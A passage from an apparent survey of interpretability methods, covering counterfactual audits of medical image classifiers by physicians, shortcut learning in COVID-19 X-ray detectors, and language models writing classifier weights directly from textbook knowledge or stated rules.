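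Ahmed describes Weight Oracles, a recent system that trains language models to read raw weights in stages. The trained model can pass steps that involve no weights to ordinary code. When tested on simulating small transformers, it reached up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases. This is strong evidence that a trained model can follow a network's arithmetic, and nobody has shown that Claude can do so without tools. But simulating a network gives the same answers as running it, and the model would still have to explain the calculation in a sentence.

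Training a model to write that sentence requires many networks with known descriptions. The informal *weight oracles notes* suggest generating flow charts, training a network to follow each one, and then training the oracle to recover each flow chart from the network's weights. The flow chart provides a definite answer to check the oracle's output against, as the planted decision trees did in *Pando*.

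Other models are trained to interpret activations, the values inside a network while it processes an input. According to Ahmed, Activation Oracles learn to answer arbitrary questions about activations, and natural-language autoencoders learn to explain them without labelled examples. An autoencoder has one part that compresses its input and another that rebuilds it. If the compressed form is text, the quality of the reconstruction can guide training, so nobody has to write example explanations. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activations, but the text may not be in a form that helps a person. Each explanation covers activations from only one input, so describing a whole classifier this way would mean combining many explanations.

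Training would not remove the problem of prior knowledge. A reader that has seen only networks built from flow charts might answer with a flow chart for any network, much as Claude answered "English" for Python. For Casper's number-pair network, a flow chart could neatly describe the program that produced the labels and still be wrong about the network. To detect such mistakes, researchers would have to test trained readers on networks with kinds of rules they did not see in training, and renumber the outputs as Ahmed did.

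## Skin, eye and chest image classifiers described by physicians

Several teams have used generative models, which produce new images, to make pairs of pictures that a classifier labels differently, such as two pictures of the same mole, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. Something in the difference between the pictures must have changed the classifier's answer. The teams asked physicians to describe that difference, which doctors can do even though few could read a network's weights.

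### Altering a mole until the answer changes

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), audited five classifiers on the task of telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. DeepDerm is a copy of a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm is an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller version of a competition winner. The audit went like this:

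1. Train a generator for each classifier. It takes a photograph and a target score, and returns an altered photograph that should get that score.
2. Make two versions of each photograph, one aimed at a melanoma score of 0.05 and the other at 0.95.
3. Discard the pair if the classifier does not give the two versions different answers, or if a dermatologist sees obvious flaws such as watery blobs.
4. Show the remaining pairs to two dermatologists, in random order and without the classifier's answers. Ask which picture looks more like melanoma and what differs between them.
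5. Count how often the dermatologists name each difference, and whether it belongs to the "malignant" or the "benign" picture.

For example, Scanoma gave one photograph a score of 0.82. The benign version, which had a paler mole and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin, scored 0.08, and the malignant version scored 0.94.

During training, the generator tries to minimise

*R* + *A* + 3*B*

where *R* is large if a second network can tell the altered pictures from real ones, *A* is large if the classifier's score misses the target, and *B* is large if the generator can't turn the altered picture back into the original. *B* stops it from simply swapping in a different mole. The method's inventors had multiplied *B* by 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered this to 3, because they wanted changes that a person could see. The size of the differences that the dermatologists had to describe therefore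 depended partly on a setting that the researchers chose by eye.

The study used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. With five classifiers, that makes 960 pairs. The dermatologists, who each had six years' experience, took about half an hour per 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours each. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still type in new ones.

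A photograph had to give a usable pair for all five classifiers. In the collection of ordinary photographs, 889 images met this requirement, so the results describe the classifiers' behaviour on a selected tenth of the collection.

### What the dermatologists named

DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis, gives a revised account of the results. These are some of the main features:

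| Feature | Classifier's usual response | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant, with one exception | Sound |
| More colours in the mole | More malignant | Sound |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant (DeepDerm, Scanoma, SSCD) | Sound |
| Blue-white haze over the mole | More malignant, especially SIIM-ISIC | Sound |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Debatable: may reflect sun damage, but not in melanoma guidelines |
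| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermatoscope images | Debatable: may hint at the part of the body |
| Pinker picture | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | Unsound: probably lighting or camera settings |

For every classifier, the dermatologists most often named a change in how dark the mole was, and they named it in most pairs. The exception in the first row is ModelDerm, which treated darker moles as more benign in dermatoscope images, a kind of image it had never trained on.

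The two dermatologists usually agreed on which features mattered and in which direction, but not on how often those features appeared. They also generally agreed with the classifiers about which picture in a pair looked more like melanoma. DeGrave measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. ModelDerm's kappa on dermatoscope images was negative, meaning that it agreed with the dermatologists less often than expected by chance. Scanoma agreed with them best, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

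### Whose habit is it?

A difference between two altered pictures might come from the generator rather than the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues found this problem in the original version of their method, which compared each altered picture with real pictures that got a similar score from the classifier. This rewarded the generator for adding anything typical of those real pictures, even if it didn't affect the classifier's score.

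The researchers demonstrated the fault with a red dot. They trained a new classifier on photographs without dots, then put a dot in the corner of every melanoma photograph used to train the generator. The classifier had not learned to associate the dot with melanoma, but the original method still changed the dot along with the diagnosis. The researchers then compared altered pictures with real pictures of every kind, and the revised generator left the dot unchanged.

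The team also tested one of the named features without using a generator or an expert. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in the collection and recorded how the scores changed. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. The largest average change was 0.17, for DeepDerm. The test is strong evidence for the colour finding. The team knew of no reliable way to add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else, so the other descriptions depend more on the generator.

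The dermatologists often noticed darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions of ordinary photographs. This could mean that a classifier responds to skin tone, shadow or camera exposure, and a similar test did not settle which. The 2023 paper presented the finding as evidence of how bias against darker skin might arise. The interpretation in the thesis is more tentative, because three ways of changing an image's brightness led to different conclusions.

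The generator can also fail to reveal a feature that the classifier uses. DeGrave warns that generators of this type are poor at making large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter the size of a mole even if a classifier depends on it. If the dermatologists seldom mention size, that is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

Newer generators produce more convincing images, but the problem remains. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, a 2026 study, found that radiologists detected few of the artificial chest X-rays when they saw them on their own. Flaws may be easier to spot beside a real image. In the skin audit, the generator made both pictures in each pair, so a flaw could count as a difference only if it appeared in just one of them. Another 2026 study, *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays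 to enhance diagnostic learning*, showed medical students and doctors a real X-ray beside a version altered to show a different condition, and asked which was real. It explores such images as a teaching aid, and students could learn a misleading detail from them.

### One list, many possible rules

Suppose the dermatologists report that a classifier responds to dark moles and to moles with many colours. The classifier might call a mole malignant only if it has both features, or if it has either one. Under both rules, the answer would change between an image of a pale, single-coloured mole and one of a dark, many-coloured mole, so the dermatologists would write down the same two features. But the two rules give different answers for a dark mole with only one colour. Ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations, and a list of the features would not show how the classifier answers for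 most of them.

DeGrave acknowledges that the method doesn't show how features interact. The counts can't serve as weights either. A feature may come up often because the classifier is sensitive to it, because many moles have it, because the generator changes it easily, or because dermatologists are good at noticing it.

The audit identified several things that influence each classifier, including some that should not, so Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author, was only partly right when she told Stanford HAI that the method lets people "see what's going on under the hood". The audit did not measure fidelity, and a list of influences without a rule for combining them gives too few definite predictions to measure it. Researchers could get a rule by asking dermatologists to record the named features in new photographs, fitting a small decision tree to the classifier's answers, and testing the tree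 on photographs not used to fit it.

### One change at a time

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google made it easier to tell which change to an image affects a classifier's answer. They studied eight tasks using photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Their generator, StylEx, rebuilds each image from a long list of numbers that work like sliders. One slider might widen the blood vessels and another might darken the whole picture.

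The program moves one slider at a time and records the classifier's response. It ranks the sliders by how often they change the classifier's predicted probability by more than 0.15, and drops any that push the prediction in opposite directions. This leaves features with a consistent effect, which are the easiest to describe. But this filter could remove a feature that matters in opposite ways in different contexts, as hair did for the skin classifiers.

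A panel of engineers, social scientists and a physician who specialised in that type of image then looked at the changes. The physician described what was changing, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. They sorted the features roughly as follows:

| Change in the image | Answer it makes more likely | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens of the eye | Cataract | Known sign |
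| Wider veins in the retina | Smoker | Known sign |
| Larger left side of the heart | Abnormal chest X-ray | Known sign |
| Paler edge of the eyelid | Poorly controlled blood sugar | Possible new sign |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Likely confounder |
| Darker X-ray | Abnormal chest X-ray | Likely confounder |

A confounder here is something correlated with the diagnosis in the data that isn't a sign of the disease. The panel needed more than medical knowledge to recognise one. Low haemoglobin is common in women of childbearing age, and the eyeliner slider also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The darker X-rays may have come from portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department.

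Even more strangely, a thicker pale ring around the cornea made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar, although both tend to become more common with age. The panel suggested that this was because the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained would be unusually healthy. An ophthalmologist who knew only the anatomy of the eye would have been unlikely to work this out.

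Lang and colleagues say that these explanations are hypotheses and that the method was not designed to show causes. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a 2025 review, repeats this limit. The evidence for the pale eyelid is particularly weak. The panel linked it to blocked oil glands, which are more common in people with diabetes, but also listed make-up and hygiene as possible confounders. The classifier also performed poorly on this task, with an AUC of only 0.70. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Lang and colleagues had intended to study classifiers with an AUC above about 0.8, but four of the eight fell short.

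Even an obvious change can be hard to name consistently. Lang and colleagues attribute the "abnormal" answers to overexposed X-rays in one place and to underexposed ones in another. The experts could see other changes when the program animated the slider, but could neither describe them clearly nor explain them. Hewitt and colleagues expected this situation, in which a network uses a concept that people have no word for. Letting experts write freely, as the skin audit did, frees them from a fixed menu, but they are still limited by their vocabulary.

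### Telling sex from a retina

Ophthalmologists do not normally try to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, and had no rule for doing so. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could, with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in a journal letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then trained another network for the task in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its AUC as 0.93. It was right about 86.5% of people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and 78.6% of people in a separate set of photographs. About 54% of the UK Biobank participants in Lang and colleagues' study were women, so always answering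 "female" would be right much less often.

The signal is real, and one way to identify it is to find the part of the image that most affects the network's answer. For Korot and colleagues' network, this was the area around the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. For Munk and colleagues' network, which had an AUC of 0.80, it was the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The two networks may use different cues, and a reader who knows the location still does not know what to look for there.

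Another approach starts with features that people can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study in which the same researchers measured the shape of the optic disc, the paths of the blood vessels and the colour near the disc in young adults, then combined these measurements in a weighted sum to predict sex. Women's retinas tended to have a more oval disc, more green and blue in the image, and an upper artery that ran closer to the fovea. The sum had an AUC of 0.78, well below the best networks, although the networks were tested on different people.

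This gives ophthalmologists a usable rule about retinas, but it doesn't describe a network. DeGrave notes that it is unclear whether the networks use the same features. To find out, researchers could calculate the weighted sum for a network's own test photographs and see how often it agrees with the network's output, especially where the network is wrong.

Lang and colleagues came closer to describing a network. They trained one with an AUC of 0.94 and found a slider that made a prediction of "male" more likely. The panel described the change as more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina. Moving the slider changes the network's output, so the slider has passed a kind of intervention test. That test does not confirm the panel's description, because the slider may also change something that the ophthalmologist did not mention. Lang and colleagues also report that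 more pigment makes a prediction of "female" more likely. Pigment can hide the vessels behind it, so both descriptions could refer to the same change.

The finding about the vessels was also the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The panel thought short-sightedness or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in this collection. If so, the summary "It answers 'male' when the deeper vessels are easy to see" could be true of the network but useless as a rule about men and women elsewhere.

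### X-ray classifiers that recognised the source

Some classifiers are easy to describe briefly because they do something simple and wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported that their networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks and concluded that they mostly relied on shortcuts (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021).

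In the training data, most X-rays of infected patients came from figures in publications, while those of uninfected patients came from one American hospital. The explanations "It recognises COVID-19" and "It recognises which collection the X-ray came from" therefore made the same predictions for every training image, much like temperature and pulse in the clinic example. The network's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same two collections but fell to 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals, losing about half its advantage over guessing.

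To find the cues, the researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced the networks. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained a generator to make X-rays from one collection look like those from the other, and it often changed the same things. It changed the lungs too, where signs of the disease would be, so the networks may have used some genuine evidence.

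In an experiment in DeGrave's thesis, the team swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to just under 50% for the uninfected patient, but fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% for the infected patient. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The marker clearly influenced this network but did not determine its answer by itself.

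The team removed the markers by cropping the X-rays to their central 75% and trained the network again, but it did no better on other hospitals' images. DeGrave suggests that the new network switched to other cues, such as the position of the shoulder blades or the brightness of the image. If so, "It reads the letters in the corner" would be true only of the first network, while "It recognises the source of the image" would be largely true of both. The description that fits both networks is vaguer, and a hospital could not use it to predict which X-rays will fool the network.

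According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers audited hundreds of networks because training varies from run to run. Earlier teams had typically published influence maps for only one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts. A person needs little training to spot a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but has to look at enough images to see that the network keeps using it.

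Testing in another hospital helps, but it can miss shortcuts that also work there. In both of the team's data sets, for instance, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. Better training data helped more. When the team trained on X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals and period, the AUC on outside images rose from 0.70 to 0.80, with about a twentieth as many training images. The influence maps then highlighted the lungs more often, though they still partly highlighted the shortcuts.

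## Medical image classifiers written from textbook knowledge

Medical textbooks describe in a few sentences what doctors look for in an image. If such sentences captured the whole task, a network written from them should do about as well as one trained on labelled images. Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Like Takehi and colleagues, they used weight-space programming, with each language model writing all the weights of a small classifier in a single reply. Neither model had tools or saw any of the images.

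A high score would show that a short description of the task is enough to do it. It would not prove that trained networks follow the textbook, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways.

### A network small enough to write

The network takes a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels and works in four steps:

1. Slide ten filters across the image. Each filter multiplies the nine pixels of a 3 × 3 patch by nine weights and adds a constant.
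2. Replace negative results with zero, which leaves a map of where each filter responds.
3. Lay a 7 × 7 grid over each map and average the values in each cell. A cell covers 4 × 4 pixels.
4. Compute a logit for each output from the 490 averages.

If *g*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the average for filter *k* in the cell at row *i* and column *j*, the logit for output *o* is

logitₒ = *c*ₒ + Σ *M*ₒₖ(*i*, *j*) *g*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

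where the sum runs over all ten filters and 49 cells, and *c*ₒ is a constant. Each *M* is the amount of evidence that one feature in one place provides for one answer. A network with a single output has 591 weights, and one with 14 outputs has 6,974.

Lindholz and colleagues used only one layer of filters so that they could give a medical reason for every weight. Unlike the car unit in InceptionV1, these filters act directly on the pixels, so there are no earlier units to explain.

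### From a sentence about ultrasound to a weight

One task is to tell malignant breast tumours from normal or benign tissue in ultrasound images. The network's single logit is positive for "normal or benign". In the first of its three replies, Claude wrote that malignant masses tend to be large, dark and central.

To detect "dark", it gave all nine pixels in a patch a weight of −1/9 and added a constant of −0.3. If *m* is the average brightness of the patch, from −1 for black to 1 for white, the filter's output is

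max(0, −*m* − 0.3)

A dark patch with an average of −0.8 gives 0.5, and a mid-grey patch gives 0.

To encode "central", Claude gave this filter a weight of −0.3 in the nine middle cells of the grid and a smaller negative weight in most of the cells around them. A middle cell full of dark patches lowers the logit by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The logit starts at 1.2, so eight such cells only bring it down to zero. If nothing else in the image changes the logit, all nine must be dark before the answer becomes "malignant". The mass must therefore also be "large", because nine cells cover 18% of the image.

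Other weights came from other sentences:

| Claude's stated reason | What the filter detects | Where it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant masses are dark and central | Dark patch | Nine middle cells | −0.3 |
| Bright tissue in the middle means there is no lesion | Bright patch | Nine middle cells | +0.15 |
| Benign cysts often have a bright area beneath them | Dark above, bright below | Middle and just below | +0.2 |

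A radiologist can check the sign and location of each weight against the textbook. The size is harder to check because textbooks don't specify whether a dark cell should count for 0.3 or 0.2, or how much brightness beneath a lump should outweigh it. Training would set those numbers from examples, but Claude had to guess them.

### How well the sentences worked

Lindholz and colleagues scored the networks by AUC. An AUC of 0.67 on ten malignant and ten benign images, for example, means that the network ranks 67 of the 100 malignant-benign pairs in the right order. For tasks with several classes, they averaged the AUC over the classes. For the written networks, the table gives the average over three replies.

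| Task | Written by Claude | Written by Astra | Trained on 256 labels | Trained on full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 14 findings | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.654 |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.934 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.670 | 0.677 | 0.820 | 0.841 |
| CT, 11 organs, seen from below | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.896 | 0.982 |
| CT, 11 organs, seen from the front | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.908 | 0.983 |
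| CT, 11 organs, seen from the side | 0.759 | 0.721 | 0.875 | 0.957 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.828 | 0.892 |

The trained networks have the same layout as the written ones. Guessing scores 0.5, and Claude's written networks gained 56% as much over that score as the networks trained on the full data. They did best on pneumonia, where a textbook sign such as cloudy lungs fills much of the image. On the 14 chest findings they scored close to guessing, but so did the network trained on 256 labels, so the sentences may not be the cause.

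Both models' networks also beat MedSigLIP on five of the six tasks. MedSigLIP is a medical model with about 400 million weights for processing images, which the researchers used without labelled examples of the tasks. They acknowledge that they put it at a disadvantage by enlarging the tiny images and not tuning its text prompts.

### Two readings of one definition

The seventh task was to classify whether the uterus bends forwards or backwards against the cervix in artificial side-view MRI images. The images had been public only since February 2026, so they were probably not in either language model's training data. Claude's networks had an average AUC of 0.764 and Astra's 0.136, while the same network trained on 117 labelled images reached 0.996.

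An AUC of 0.136 is much worse than guessing, so Astra's networks usually ranked the images the wrong way round. Both models correctly assumed that the front of the body was on the left, and treated a line sloping like "/" as a sign of bending backwards and "\" as a sign of bending forwards. Claude applied this rule across the whole image.

Astra followed the definition in the prompt more literally. The definition refers to the angle between the uterus and the canal of the cervix, so Astra compared the slope in the upper part of the image with the slope in the lower part, which it treated as the location of the canal. But the images were cropped differently, so the lower slope counted in the wrong direction. Using only the bottom three rows of the grid, Astra's networks scored between 0.121 and 0.241, and Claude's between 0.769 and 0.923.

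Reversing the sign of Astra's output would turn 0.136 into 0.864, which is better than Claude's score. Its filters had picked up a useful difference between the images, and a few labelled examples would have shown that the sign was wrong. The anatomical definition was true, but a network also depends on where things appear in the image, and the prompt did not describe their positions.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found a similar divide when Astra wrote networks for their benchmark. Astra passed all 85 instances in which the specification determined what the network should compute, but only 19 of the 41 scored on real data it could not see.

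### Written and trained weights side by side

Between 22% and 94% of the weights in each of Claude's networks were exactly zero. The rest were mostly round numbers such as 0.25 and 0.5, and none of Claude's networks had more than 145 different values. The trained networks had no zeros and between 554 and 2,865 different values. Astra's networks had fewer zeros than Claude's but also had few different values.

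For the uterus, Claude wrote four of the ten filters as standard edge detectors, each for one direction, and left the other six empty. Astra filled all ten with patterns from image-processing textbooks. Training produced smooth mixtures that matched no standard filter.

Lindholz and colleagues also checked whether the evidence used by written and trained networks came from the same parts of the image. For each grid cell, they calculated how much more it added to a class's logit in images of that class than in other images, which gave a map of 49 numbers for each network. They then correlated the maps. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern, and −1 means the opposite pattern.

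| Class | Claude and trained | Astra and trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Malignant breast tumour | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| Left kidney | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Liver | −0.02 | −0.37 |
| Uterus | 0.34 | −0.48 |

The breast result shows that such a map is a poor guide to accuracy. Claude's map was much closer to the trained network's than Astra's, yet Claude's and Astra's average AUCs were almost equal, and both were far below the trained network's. Two networks can take evidence from the same cell but respond to different things in it. Each model's map also comes from only the first of its three replies.

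The researchers think the main advantage of written networks is that a radiologist can review them. They argue that a written rule cannot rely on shortcuts such as text markers without anyone noticing, as trained X-ray classifiers have done. A written network cannot have learned such a shortcut from data, but a filter for bright patches still responds to a white letter or a brighter scanner setting just as it does to bright tissue. Someone who agrees with every sentence therefore still has to test the network.

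### Was it the sentences or the writer?

The network trained on full data has the same layout but much better weights. The gap may exist because training found details that no textbook mentions, because the language models chose poor sentences from the textbook, or because they chose good sentences but sized the weights badly.

The written classifiers' scores may also overstate the value of textbook knowledge, because the first six data sets are well known and Claude may remember details of them. Claude began its ultrasound reply by recalling that about 73% of the images were normal or benign. The prompt did not mention this, and the true figure is 73.1%. That fact alone could not raise the AUC, because using it would add the same amount to every image's logit and leave the images in the same order. But Claude also described what malignant masses look like "in this dataset", which could help,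 and Lindholz and colleagues could not separate that kind of knowledge from general medical knowledge.

Tables of numbers make it easier to find the cause of a gap, because researchers can invent the rule behind the data. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, gave an older model, Claude Opus 5, all the training rows of small data sets. The model had to find the rule by reading the rows and then write a network with eight hidden neurons, without running any code.

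In one problem, four clusters of points lie at the corners of a parallelogram, and opposite corners have the same label. Let *p* and *q* be a point's positions relative to two lines through the centre, so that the label depends on whether *p* and *q* have the same sign. Claude used

|*p* + *q*| − |*p* − *q*|

which is positive if the signs match and negative if they differ. For *p* = 2 and *q* = 1 it gives 3 − 1 = 2, and for *p* = 2 and *q* = −1 it gives 1 − 3 = −2. Each absolute value needs two neurons. The network classified all 120 test points correctly, compared with 96.6% for a trained network of the same design.

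In another problem, the networks had to predict a number instead of a class, and the rule was a surface with three folds. Claude's network explained 51% of the variation in the test data, while the trained network explained 86%. Grok 4.7, working from the same rows, wrote a network that explained 84%, so the rule was simple enough to write down. Claude had looked only for folds parallel to an axis, and the real ones ran diagonally. Nearly all of the gap between Claude's network and the trained one therefore came from how Claude wrote the rule, and the same could be true of the medical networks. A written network's score shows only how well one stated rule works, and a better rule may exist.

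Sometimes the network itself limits accuracy. Claude used data on 300 concrete mixtures to work out how strength depends on age and ingredients. For example, strength rose by 20.6 megapascals between the first day and the seventh, but by only 0.7 between days 90 and 180. The resulting network explained 74% of the variation among 705 other mixtures. The trained version explained 79%, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, explained 87%. Before the test, Claude had predicted one cause of the network's errors. Ageing multiplies the strength of a mixture, but the network could only add a fixed amount for age. The correction can be stated in one sentence, but a network of eight neurons cannot easily compute it.

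Claude's memory of famous data sets does not seem to explain these results. A simple network written by Claude was 92% accurate on Iris, a collection of flower measurements found in many textbooks, and 96% accurate on a disguised version of the same data.

### Classifiers written from word lists

Writing a network's weights is easier when each input already has a meaning. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the names of four news topics and a list of 2,000 common words, but no articles. The simplest network it wrote was a bag-of-words model with a separate set of word scores for each topic. It classified 84.5% of test articles correctly. Ordinary training needed about 4,200 labelled articles to match that, and with 10,000 it reached only 86.6%.

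The same method mostly failed on CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks that Claude wrote for the raw pixels were 21% to 28% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Training the same designs on 45,000 labelled photographs raised accuracy to between 49% and 71%. Ok and Lee attribute the failure to the fact that a weight on a single pixel has no meaning that a writer can name. Medical images are probably harder for this method than words but easier than ordinary photographs. The middle of a chest X-ray shows roughly the same part of the body in every patient, whereas the middle of a photograph could show anything.

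Claude did much better when another trained network had first sorted patches of the photographs into 256 kinds. Claude looked at five photographs containing each kind, named the objects in them, and wrote a table of scores that was 96.1% accurate. But a classifier trained on the same 256 kinds reached 95.8% with only 100 labels. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the sorting, which nobody had described, much as the bird formulas relied on another network to recognise a white belly.

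Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, tested whether a short description of a written network is enough to rebuild it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote text classifiers and revised them after seeing their scores on practice examples. One sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, using about 400 keyword patterns in order of priority. For example, it labels a question that starts with "who" as needing a person, and a very short one that starts with "what is" as needing a definition. It was 87.3% accurate with six classes. Another adds up evidence from 1,515 word patterns to judge whether a film review is positive, and reverses positive evidence that follows a word like "not". This method is close to the two-sentence description of the trained review classifier.

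Claude then described each network in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt it from the description alone. Over four language tasks, the rebuilt networks were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate on average. This small loss is weak evidence for the descriptions, because Claude could sometimes write a better classifier without one. The rebuilt networks' errors are more informative, as their average correlation with the originals' errors was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for networks written without a description. The descriptions therefore conveyed something about when the networks go wrong, which the promoter rules hardly did. But 196 words cannot list 400 keyword patterns, so the new session had to fill in most of them from its knowledge of English.

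### Programs in network form

Written networks for games have the same sparse, rounded weights as the medical ones. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), language models read the source code of 20 unpublished games and designed networks to play new levels. In the networks written by the four best models, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks use arithmetic to do logic. For example, if *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, *a* × *b* means "*a* and *b*", and 1 − *a* means "not *a*". Lehmann calls them "programs in network form". Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, found a similar style in a digit classifier that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote using hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning.

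Lehmann also tested the writers' explanations in five networks with a fixed layout by disabling parts that the writers had named. He wrote down beforehand what should happen, and was right about 14 of 17 effects. In one network, disabling the part that spreads a signal from cell to cell across the board cut success on new levels from 97% to zero. As with Astra's Breakout network, the writers had designed each part for its job.

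Ordinary programs with similar limits solved 91% of the new levels, and the networks solved 79%. When a language model's program failed at a game, its network nearly always failed too. Lehmann suggests that the language model first works out a solution in symbols and then translates it into weights, though he notes that any harder output format could produce the same pattern.

If he is right, a written network has a short description because it began as one, and we can infer little from this about trained networks. Writing and training can produce very different networks even with the same layout. Astra's networks solved 89% of the new levels with the weights it wrote, but 1% after Lehmann reset those weights and trained the networks in the usual way.
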